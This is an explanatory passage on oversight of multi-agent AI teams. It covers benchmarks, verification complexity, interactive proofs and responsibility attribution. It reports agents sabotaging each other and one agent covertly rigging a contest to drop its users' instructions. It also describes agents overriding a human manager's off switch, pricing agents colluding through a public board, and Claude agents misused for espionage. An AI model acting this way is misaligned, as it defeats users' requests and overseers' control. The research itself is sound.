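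Splitting information between agents doesn't always hurt their performance. On travel-planning tasks generated by Babu and colleagues, agents that held split facts and discussed them in the ordinary way averaged 50 per cent, while agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged 37 per cent. Discussion can evidently help agents work through material that they handle badly when they get it all at once.

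### When agents know that something is missing

HiddenBench doesn't tell agents that others hold different facts. Agents in many deployed teams do know this, because their instructions assign each one a part of the work. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with 30 computational problems, such as sorting a list or finding its largest number. It divides the data among 2 to 100 agents, includes no misleading shared facts, and describes the structure of the task in the instructions.

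These agents communicate, and sometimes efficiently. When they had to find a maximum, most of them sent their results to a single agent. But DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three open models, still succeeded only 37 per cent of the time on average. Its success rate was 62 per cent on problems where one agent can combine everyone's results and 12 per cent on those where any agent may need data from any other. Larger teams did worse, and on the hardest problems teams of 50 GPT-OSS-120B agents never succeeded, while one agent with the same data succeeded 27 per cent of the time.

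From this, the Silo-Bench paper concludes that the agents exchange information well and fail mainly when combining it. Its classification of about 300 runs is more mixed. Roughly half succeeded. In 37 per cent, agents submitted an answer before gathering enough data; one had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. In 30 per cent, agents ended with different answers, and in 29 per cent, an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly, for example giving 619 instead of 620. These categories overlap. Only the last is purely a failure of reasoning, and running code would prevent many of these errors. Stopping too early shows poor judgement, but it also leaves the agent without facts it needs.

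Newer models still often fail to ask other agents for information they need. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs with models that included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with private documents and could look up the others in a directory. The agents acted for different people or organizations, but in some scenarios, such as preparing legal documents, they all had the same goal. Whether the lead agent contacted anyone depended mostly on whether its instructions named documents that another agent held. In one antitrust case, the lead agent said it had not reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it, but an agent it never contacted had the report.

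An overseer who reads "not provided" can't tell whether a document doesn't exist or nobody asked for it. Lead agents also often submitted their work before replies arrived, and did so more often in larger teams. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found agents failing to act on information they had. One shopping agent noticed that a warehouse record contradicted a merchant's claim to be out of stock, but abandoned the purchase anyway. Their study shows that both kinds of failure occur with recent models, but not how often.

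Even a single agent can have this difficulty when its users hold the private information. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found that models scheduling a meeting for several people struggled to identify which details they still needed, and sometimes settled on a time prematurely.

### What failure records can miss

Another approach is to collect records of failed runs and classify the failures. The best-known classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for running teams of agents and distinguishes 14 types of failure. Six of these types involve misalignment between agents, or breakdowns in how they work together, and account for about 32 per cent of the failures. Withholding information accounts for only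 0.85 per cent of all failures, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 per cent.

These shares are surprisingly small compared with the hidden-profile results. One likely reason is that a team writing a program from one public description has few decisive private facts to withhold. Another possible reason is that someone reading a trace can recognize a withheld fact only if the trace shows that an agent had it, and a record of messages alone doesn't show facts that nobody mentioned. The models are also old by now (they include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so the percentages are a poor guide to current teams, but the categories are still useful for describing failures.

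### Eighty agents building one game

Hidden-profile groups make one decision, but agents that build software together keep changing what the others have to work with. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared version of the game, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits that takes effect once someone merges it.

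Anthropic tracked what share of pull requests agents merged and how much they worked on the same files. The merged share fell as swarms grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting edits and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

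Keeping to separate files is a reasonable response to private information, because agents have less need to know each other's reasons when their edits don't touch what the others depend on. But the parts of a game still have to fit together, and none of the swarms produced a good game. The games were hard to learn and had inscrutable interfaces. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in game design, so the result is weak evidence about coordination, but it does show that an overseer can't judge such a team by its merge rate alone.

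Telling agents which kinds of teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. In an early version of the experiment, 30 identical agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. Like the two people who can't tell which of them is acting first, these agents had nothing to distinguish their positions, so they made the same choice.

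### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Sometimes the missing fact is what another agent is trying to do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model shared a machine, and each had to translate the same Python program into a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. They were not strictly a team, because their instructions conflicted, but a user who runs several agents could create this situation by accident.

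The agents discovered one another through the effects of their work on the shared machine. An agent that saw its work undone had to guess why, unlike Witsenhausen's second agent, which knows the first agent's policy. The real cause was that the agents had different instructions, but all the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

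Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted the outcomes into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution, while the rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes, whereas most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The 98 per cent includes some episodes in which one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic therefore cautions that more capable models aren't simply better at this, since they can also take forceful action faster.

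In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict, cleaned up after themselves and asked a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language performed best. One agent privately looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. An overseer who counted every truce as a success would miss that the agents had decided among themselves which user's request to fulfil.

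## Verifying what a team will do

Before running a team of agents, an overseer wants to know whether the team will work well enough and whether it could do serious harm. How hard this is to find out depends on what the overseer knows about the agents' policies and on whether the question is about one joint policy or every joint policy the agents could follow.

### When the overseer knows the policies

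If the overseer knows every agent's policy and has a model of the environment, it can verify what the team will do by calculation. For agents that act many times, a full table of actions is usually too large to write down, so researchers often describe each agent by a *finite-state controller*, which has a small number of memory states. The agent's current memory state determines its next action, and each new observation moves it to another memory state.

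Bernstein and colleagues show how to compute the value of a team of such agents. Let q = (q₁, …, qₙ) list the agents' current memory states, and let γ be a number below 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. The value of being in state s with memory states q satisfies

V(s, q) = Σₐ P(a | q) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′, o | s, a) P(q′ | q, a, o) V(s′, q′) ]

where the inner sum runs over the next states s′, joint observations o and next memory states q′. There is one equation for each combination of s and q. All of them are linear, so a computer can solve them by standard methods.

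For example, suppose a job alternates between two stages, and two agents should both choose A in stage 1 and both choose B in stage 2. If both choose correctly, the team gains 1 and moves to the other stage. Otherwise it loses 1 and stays where it is. Neither agent can see the stage, so each alternates between A and B. With two stages and two memory states per agent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equations, one for each combination. Let γ = 0.9 and let the job begin in stage 1. If both agents start with A, they are right at every step, so V = 1 + 0.9V and V = 10. If one starts with A and the other with B, they never match, so V = −1 + 0.9V and V = −10. The agents follow the same rule in both cases, but the value depends on how their memory states line up, so the overseer needs equations for every combination.

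The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five memory states each, in an environment with 100 states, give 100 × 5¹⁰ equations, nearly a billion, and each additional agent multiplies this by five. If an estimate is enough, the overseer may be better off simulating the team. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 simulated runs will be within about 0.01 of the true value 95 per cent of the time, however many agents there are.

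Agents that can write and run programs are harder to check, even one at a time. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a program and, if that program finishes, runs a second, dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires knowing whether the first program ever finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. They also show that any algorithm for predicting safety is wrong about an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

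Real agents have limited context and running time. An algorithm can therefore always find the answer, but Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the overseer has a full description of the agent. These results rule out a fast check that is right about every agent, but not a fast check that errs on the side of caution. For example, a filter that lets an agent run only ten vetted programs is easy to verify, but it also blocks many harmless programs.

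### Proving that no joint policy does better

Suppose a team succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and its developer says that no other joint policy would do better. In the NEXP-complete planning problem of Bernstein and colleagues, the task is to decide whether any joint policy reaches a given level of performance, and a joint policy that reaches it serves as the certificate for a "yes". The developer is claiming that the answer is "no" for any level above 80 per cent, which is a claim about every joint policy.

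Certifying such a "no" is complete for *coNEXP*, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that can be checked in exponential time. In NEXP, the "yes" answers have such certificates. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. If they differ, then for some teams the developer's claim is true but has no certificate that can be checked even in exponential time. The claim can still have a short proof for particular teams, as it does in the two-alarm problem.

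The same question arises when the overseer wants a guarantee against harm that holds whatever the agents do. Let the reward be 1 if the team deletes a customer's data and 0 otherwise. With a complete model of the environment, the overseer can easily check whether deletion is possible at all by looking for a sequence of actions and chance events that leads to it. Deciding whether the agents could make deletion at least 1 per cent likely is as hard as the planning problem, because the answer depends on how well they can coordinate using what each of them sees. The overseer can therefore verify permissions that make an outcome impossible much more easily than arrangements meant to keep it rare.

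### When the overseer can only run tests

When the agents are language models, the overseer usually has neither their exact policies nor a model of the environment, and so has to rely on test runs. Test runs give good estimates of average behavior but poor estimates of rare combinations of events.

Suppose each of ten agents independently has a 1-in-10 chance of making an unusual observation, and the team fails only when all ten do so in the same run. The team then fails once in 10¹⁰ runs on average. Testing the agents one at a time doesn't reveal this failure, because each agent can handle its own unusual observation as long as at least one other agent's observation is normal.

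Testing the whole team can reveal the failure but takes far too long. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when N is about 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰, the overseer therefore needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ runs without a failure. With a thousand copies of the team running at once and one second per run, this would take almost a year.

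A failure this rare may not matter if the agents' observations are independent, since a team that ran a million times a day would encounter it about once in 27 years. But if all ten agents make their unusual observation because of the same event, such as an outage of a service they all use, the team fails in one run out of ten. Tests of single agents give identical results in the two cases, although the failure rate is a billion times higher in the second. Thirty runs of the whole team would have about a 96 per cent chance of revealing the failure in the second case, so even a few joint tests are useful.

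The overseer can do much better by controlling what the agents see. With ten observations, each either normal or unusual, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and trying each once is enough to find the failure if the agents respond the same way every time. The overseer must also know which observations matter, and the agents must behave in the test as they would in deployment. With real documents and tool outputs, the overseer rarely has such a short list of combinations to try.

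Developers' published tests still mostly involve single agents. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, looked for multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about a new model's tests. Anderson found only Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete in business, and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

### Safe agents that form an unsafe team

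A property *composes* if a team has it whenever each of its members does. Many safety properties don't compose, which *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a small example where a forbidden capability requires two others together. For instance, suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send email but can't read the records. They can leak the records together, though neither could alone.

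This failure can occur only when some capability requires two or more others together. If each capability required only one other, anything that two agents could reach jointly would already be within reach of one of them, so separate checks would be enough. The overseer can deal with the failure by pooling all the agents' capabilities and working out everything that follows from them. That calculation is quick, but writing down a complete list of capabilities is difficult. According to Anderson, in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude agents carry out subtasks that each looked benign, and Anthropic's monitoring missed what they added up to.

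### Two agents and one off switch

Willingness to accept human control can also disappear when agents work together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from an earlier single-agent model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Acting is worth some amount u to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. Only the human knows u. An agent is *corrigible* in this model if it values waiting at least as much as acting or switching off.

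A human who never made mistakes would block exactly the harmful actions, so the agent could lose nothing by waiting. Agrawal and colleagues assume a human who makes mistakes and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means a less reliable human. Suppose the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Agrawal and colleagues prove that it is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). Above that range, the agent is confident enough that the action is good that it would rather not risk a mistaken veto. With σ² = β = 1, it waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

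Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If only campaign 1 runs, the firm gains u₁, and if only campaign 2 runs, it gains u₂. If both run, they split the budget 40/60 and the firm gains 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent believes that its own campaign has a mean value of 0.48 and the other's a mean of −0.48, both with variance 1. The table gives the value that agent 1 and then agent 2 expects from each pair of choices:

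| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible when the other is off: agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), and the same is true of agent 2. But if both are on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without approval. Once it does, agent 2 prefers to launch too, because acting is worth 0.10 to it and waiting only 0.03. The only pair of choices from which neither agent wants to deviate is for both to override the manager. By their own estimates, this leaves both agents worse off than if both had waited.

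The agents override the manager because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. Each agent's decision depends on what the paper calls its *marginal contribution*. When agent 2 acts, agent 1's campaign adds 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 believes this has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. With that variance, it would wait only if the mean were at most 0.16. Agent 1 is no longer corrigible because of what agent 2 is doing, even though its beliefs about its own campaign haven't changed.

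If the value of running both campaigns were u₁ + u₂, agents that were corrigible alone would also be corrigible together, and Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents. But the guarantee can fail if running both campaigns is worth more than that sum. Suppose it is worth an extra 0.15. An agent with μ = 0.4 waits when it is alone, but if the other agent acts, its own contribution has a mean of 0.55, so it acts too. Two such agents can therefore override the manager even if they agree about what each campaign is worth.

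In the model, the agents choose simultaneously without communicating, and language models may not weigh expected values this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents become less willing to wait when their teammates act. The theorem shows that the usual experiment, in which one agent faces an off switch alone, can't settle this, so the overseer also has to test the agent while its teammates are acting without approval.

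### Questioning agents separately

Private information has mostly made the overseer's work harder so far, but an overseer who can ask questions can also benefit from it. In complexity theory, an *interactive proof* is an exchange in which a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie, while the verifier has limited computing time and can toss coins. In a good protocol, an honest prover almost always succeeds if the statement is true, and every prover almost always fails if it is false.

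With one prover, a verifier that runs in polynomial time can check exactly the statements in PSPACE. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991) proved that with two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can check everything in NEXP. Adding more provers doesn't help. For example, the verifier could check that a board with a trillion cells has a valid tiling by asking about only a tiny part of it.

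Two provers are more useful than one because a single prover can adapt its later answers to earlier questions. Isolated provers can be held to a fixed table of answers by the following cross-examination:

1. The verifier asks prover 1 all its questions.
2. It picks one of them at random and puts it to prover 2.
3. It rejects the statement if the two answers differ.

Prover 2 sees only one question and doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its answer can depend only on that question. In effect, it answers from a table of one answer per question. If any of prover 1's answers to 100 questions differs from this table, the verifier catches the difference with a probability of at least 1 in 100. If this happens in every round, the chance that the provers go uncaught for 1,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 23,000.

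Consistent answers can still be false, so the verifier also has to test the table's contents. If a tiling breaks a rule in only one place, a verifier that asks about random pairs of neighbouring cells will almost never find the error. Babai and colleagues therefore have the provers extend the table to a polynomial, which spreads any error widely. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree 10 or less, agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier compares them at one of 100,000 points chosen at random, it detects a difference with at least 99.99 per cent probability.

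The verifier can then check a sum with a trillion terms, such as the total number of broken rules on the board, in about 40 rounds, because each cell's position has 40 binary digits and each round handles one. The prover first states the total, along with a polynomial that shows how the total depends on the first digit. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total. It then replaces the digit with a random number and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there, which is a sum over one digit fewer. A prover that lied about the total almost certainly has to lie again in each round. After the last digit, the verifier only needs the table's values at a few random points. The complete proof also includes a test that the table is close to a polynomial of the required kind.

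Two provers could therefore convince a weak overseer that a team has a joint policy that reaches a given value, even if the policy is far too large to read. They would still have to find such a policy first, which is as hard as before. They also could not convince the overseer this way that no such policy exists, unless NEXP equals coNEXP.

The same isolation that makes the tiling quiz so hard to plan for also prevents dishonest provers from inventing answers as they go.

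### What isolation requires

The provers may agree on any strategy before the questioning starts, and may even talk between rounds. Two copies of the same language model would therefore meet the theorem's conditions, even though a copy is a poor reviewer of another copy's work. The verifier tests the answers against exact rules rather than relying on agreement alone. An overseer who asks two copies whether some code is secure, and trusts them because they agree, has no such rules, and both copies may have made the same mistake.

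While a round is in progress, neither prover may learn what the verifier has asked the other. If prover 2 could read prover 1's answers, it could repeat them and the cross-examination would catch nothing. The verifier also has to keep its coin tosses secret and send its messages on a fixed schedule, since their timing could convey information. Ito and Vidick (2012) proved in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* that suitable protocols still work for all of NEXP when the provers share quantum entanglement, which helps agents in the two-alarm problem.

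Isolating software agents is harder in practice than in theory. They may share files, package stores, caches or a long-term memory, any of which can carry a message. Anderson reports a 2026 incident in which agents coordinated through channels that nobody had intended for that purpose. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market. After the experimenters removed every direct channel between them, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

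An overseer can also cross-examine agents more simply, without the polynomials. Suppose one agent reports the results of 100 software tests, and the overseer has an isolated agent rerun ten of them, chosen at random after the report is final. If 30 of the reported results are false, the reruns have about a 98 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 10 per cent. Spot checks like these are good at catching widespread false reporting but not a single decisive lie. They also need questions with definite answers, such as whether the tests passed, rather than matters of judgement, such as whether a design is good.

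### Finding the liar among four scouts

Often nobody can ask questions, and an agent just receives reports that may be false. Anthropic tested how well Claude models handle this. In each episode, a *listener* made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Anthropic never told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but because of the overlap, a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts said.

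Mythos 5's route choices stayed near 85 per cent accurate as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules: one averages all the reports, and the other ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. In general, newer models came closer to the best achievable performance. These listeners had an easier task than many real overseers, because there was only one liar and the scouts didn't conspire.

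The second rule also shows how much overlap an overseer needs. If only one scout reports a fact, no other report can contradict it. If two scouts disagree about it, one of them is wrong, but the overseer can't tell which from the disagreement alone. A third report can show which one is wrong if at most one scout lies. Splitting a job so that no two agents look at the same thing saves effort, but it leaves the overseer unable to check one agent's report against another's.

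More suspicion doesn't always help. A listener that discounted every claim lacking a second source would do better against the lying scout but worse on a hidden profile, where each decisive fact comes from a single agent. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the circumstances, as it does in courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

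### Watching only the key agents

An overseer may also want to notice, during a run, that the team has stopped coordinating. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, studied how many agents someone must watch to detect this. Their examples come from a simulated team of three helicopter pilots, one scout and two attackers. The team flies to a point where the attackers should land and wait while the scout flies ahead. In one run, a sensor failed and an attacker flew on with the scout. None of the pilots noticed, although a human observer could easily see that something was wrong.

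Kaminka and Tambe define a *teamwork failure* as a disagreement about which team plan to follow. A monitor can see what the pilots do but not which plan they have in mind, and the same behaviour can fit several plans. For instance, the scout flies forward under both the plan "fly the route" and the plan "wait at the point". A monitor that always chooses the interpretation in which the pilots agree most never raises a false alarm but misses some failures. Choosing the one in which they agree least catches every failure but raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based only on the degree of agreement avoids both errors.

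A central monitor can reduce the problem by applying both interpretations and investigating only when their answers differ. This immediately settles four of the eight possible versions of the sensor failure.

The team can do better than an outside monitor if its members monitor one another. An agent is a *key agent* for two plans if its visible behaviour under one always differs from its behaviour under the other. Kaminka and Tambe prove that at least one member notices each disagreement, and nobody raises a false alarm, if every pair of plans has a key agent, every member watches the key agents, and each member assumes as much agreement as its observations allow. For example, if both attackers miss the landing point, they see the scout flying ahead and suspect nothing. But the scout knows, as an outside monitor would not, that it is following the plan "wait at the point", under which the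 attackers should have landed, so it notices the failure.

Each of the three pilots is a key agent for some pair of plans, but the proof needs only one key agent per pair. The scout and either attacker together cover every pair, so the proof can leave out the other attacker. It could leave out more agents in a larger team. A designer can also create key agents, for instance by having coding agents work in a differently named folder under each plan, so that one agent's folder name shows which plan it is following.

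The guarantee assumes that the watchers know every plan an agent might be following, and that agents report any problem they notice. It also covers only disagreements. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three pilots wait indefinitely under the same plan, and the method detects no failure. In a preliminary count, Kaminka and Tambe attributed at least 30 per cent of reported failures to breakdowns in the relationships between agents, so this method probably could not have detected many of the others.

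## Attributing a failure to an agent

Suppose the two-alarm team follows a best joint policy, in which both agents always choose site 0. When both alarms ring, the crews go to the same site and the team fails. If either agent alone had chosen site 1, the crews would have split up and the team would have succeeded. Yet neither agent departed from the policy or overlooked anything it could see.

An overseer who blamed agent 1 might tell it to choose site 1 whenever its alarm rings. That would have prevented this failure, but the team would then fail whenever agent 1's alarm rings alone. If each alarm rings half the time, the failure rate stays at 25 per cent. If each rings 10 per cent of the time, the rate rises from 1 per cent to 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent.

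An action is a *cause* of a failure if, roughly, the failure would not have happened without it. An agent is at *fault* if it acted worse than it should have, given what it knew. An agent's *responsibility* is the share of the failure we assign to it. In this run both agents' actions are causes and neither agent is at fault, so it isn't obvious how to divide responsibility between them. The team's designer could also have prevented the failure by letting agent 1 send agent 2 a single bit.

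### What would have happened otherwise

Lawyers use the *but-for test*, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when another action would have caused the same outcome. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) takes a standard example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so neither throw passes the test. The same problem can arise when two cleanup agents both decide to delete a file and one deletes it first.

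Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more flexible test of *actual causality*. It lets us hold some other facts as they actually were when we imagine changing an action. Billy's rock hit nothing. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it makes no difference whichever other facts we hold fixed.

To apply such tests to a team, we need to know what would have happened in one particular run if an agent had acted differently. A Dec-POMDP can't tell us this, because it contains only probabilities. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore rewrite it as a *structural causal model*. Every state, observation and action becomes a fixed function of earlier ones and a random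 number. For the state, this is

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, uₜ)

where aₜ₋₁ contains all the agents' actions and uₜ is the random number. All the random numbers in a run together are its *context*. If we know the context, we can replace one action, keep the random numbers as they were, and compute how the run would have gone.

Several causal models can fit the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent can use either of two servers, each of which works half the time. It picks server A, and the job fails. If a shared power supply makes the servers fail together, server B would have failed too. If maintenance always takes down exactly one of them, server B would have worked. Records of how often each server works would look the same in both cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues narrow the choice of models with a standard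 assumption that excludes one kind of implausible answer, but an overseer of a real system would have to justify such an assumption.

### Why it matters what each agent saw

Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that the Halpern–Pearl test can count an agent's action as a cause even when the agent had no control over the result. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into the water, an assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the victim would have died either way. The Halpern–Pearl test still counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had gone into the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine.

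Their own definition avoids this by taking into account what each agent knew:

1. Find a set of actions whose change would have averted the outcome, such that no smaller part of the set would have been enough.
2. Work out what each agent would have known, in the changed run, when it took each of these actions.
3. If the agent would have known exactly what it knew in the real run, count the action as part of the cause. Otherwise, count it as a *contingency*, a background condition that also has to change.

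Changing only the assassin's choice would have saved the victim, but changing only the bodyguard's would not, so only the assassin's action is a cause. Now suppose the assassin could not see the bodyguard and just happened to poison the wine. Then the bodyguard could have saved the victim by putting the antidote in the wine, so the bodyguard's choice is also a cause. The visible actions are the same in both versions, so an overseer whose trace contains only actions can't tell which agents caused the outcome, even with unlimited time to study the trace.

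### Dividing responsibility

Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring responsibility by how many actions would have had to change. If averting the outcome takes k changes (counting those in both the cause and the contingency), and m of the actions in the cause belong to agent i, then agent i's degree of responsibility is m/k. If there are several ways to avert the outcome, we use the one that gives agent i the highest value.

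For example, suppose three reviewing agents all approve a faulty change, and the majority decides. Two of them would have had to vote differently to block it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the two-alarm failure, either agent could have prevented it alone by acting differently, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, and here they total 3/2 for the reviewers and 2 for the two-alarm team.

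An agent can lower its degree of responsibility by having a worse policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who has two opportunities to poison a glass of water and takes the first. If the assassin would not have used the second opportunity, one change would have saved the victim, and the assassin's degree is 1. If the assassin would have tried again, saving the victim takes two changes. The second change counts as a contingency because the assassin would then have seen unpoisoned water, so the degree falls to 1/2. An agent that expects its overseer to judge it this way has a reason to adopt policies that would repeat its mistakes.

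Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this incentive by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of k when they calculate its degree. They also take a weighted average over all the ways to avert the outcome, with weights chosen by the overseer, instead of using only the one that gives the agent the highest degree. Even in a small card game, where two agents play five cards each and fail to win, they find 19 combinations of causes and background changes that would have led to a win. Most of the responsibility shifts from one agent to the other as the weights take more of these combinations into account.

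The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, is another common way to divide credit or blame. Let v(S) be 1 if the agents in a group S could have averted the failure by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did, and 0 otherwise. Agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all groups S that don't include agent i. This is the average difference agent i makes when the n agents join the group one at a time in random order. In the two-alarm failure, whichever agent joins first makes all the difference, so each gets 1/2.

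That calculation lets a group choose the best alternative actions. We could instead suppose that correcting an agent always means switching it to site 1. Correcting either agent then averts the failure, but correcting both sends both crews to site 1, and the team fails again. Each agent makes a difference of +1 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, which averages to 0. Applied to the same run, the rules give:

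| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over both ways to avert the failure, weighted equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value, where a group may choose its best actions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value, where correcting an agent means site 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shares also depend on whom we include. If we add the designer, who could have averted the failure alone, everyone's Shapley value becomes 1/3, although the agents did nothing different. The agents' Chockler–Halpern degrees stay at 1. All these rules correctly treat the agents alike, but none of them measures fault, and the numbers mean little unless the overseer says which rule produced them.

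### The cost of searching

Exact attribution takes a great deal of computation because the number of possible combinations of changes grows exponentially with the number of actions. A combination also counts only if no smaller part of it would have been enough to change the outcome, so confirming one requires checking its parts.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic's method searches the combinations as a tree. Along each branch, it selects a time step, then an agent, then a different action for that agent, and can then add another change. It spends more time on branches that have produced high degrees of responsibility so far. Once a combination averts the failure, the method stops adding to it, since any larger combination would contain unnecessary changes.

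Experiments tested the method on team card games, limiting each combination to four changes. In a ten-card version of Euchre, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search can take more than ten billion. These results assume that the overseer has a simulator and knows the agents' policies and the context. When the method had to guess the context from the visible run, many of its answers stayed wrong even with enough computation to solve each guessed case. More computation can't make up for a run that reveals too little about the random events.

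For language-model agents, an overseer can sometimes replace the simulator by restoring the files and running the agents again with one step altered. But the model may make different random choices, and a website may have changed since the first run. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the altered step caused the original failure, because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt without the change.

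### Reading the logs of failed teams

Most research on language-model teams uses a simpler procedure. People read the record of a failed run and label the responsible agent and step, and researchers then test whether a model picks the same ones. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used collection of these labeled failures, built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

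Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, judge it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half contained the error. GPT-4o identified the responsible agent most often when it read the whole log (53.5 per cent of the time), and the step where the error occurred most often when it went step by step (14.2 per cent). Random guessing would get about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step, averaged over the same two kinds of system. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step was close to zero for all three methods.

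The logs contain what agents produced but not the full inputs they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that there are at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures that even a developer couldn't reliably attribute from such logs. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures with complete traces, including each agent's instructions, the messages and context it received, and its exchanges with tools. They took the failures from two multi-agent systems, Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, and from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts they treat as separate components.

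They gave a diagnosing agent different amounts of this information, along with the correct answer to the original task:

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, instructions and system design, but not inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Complete trace and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

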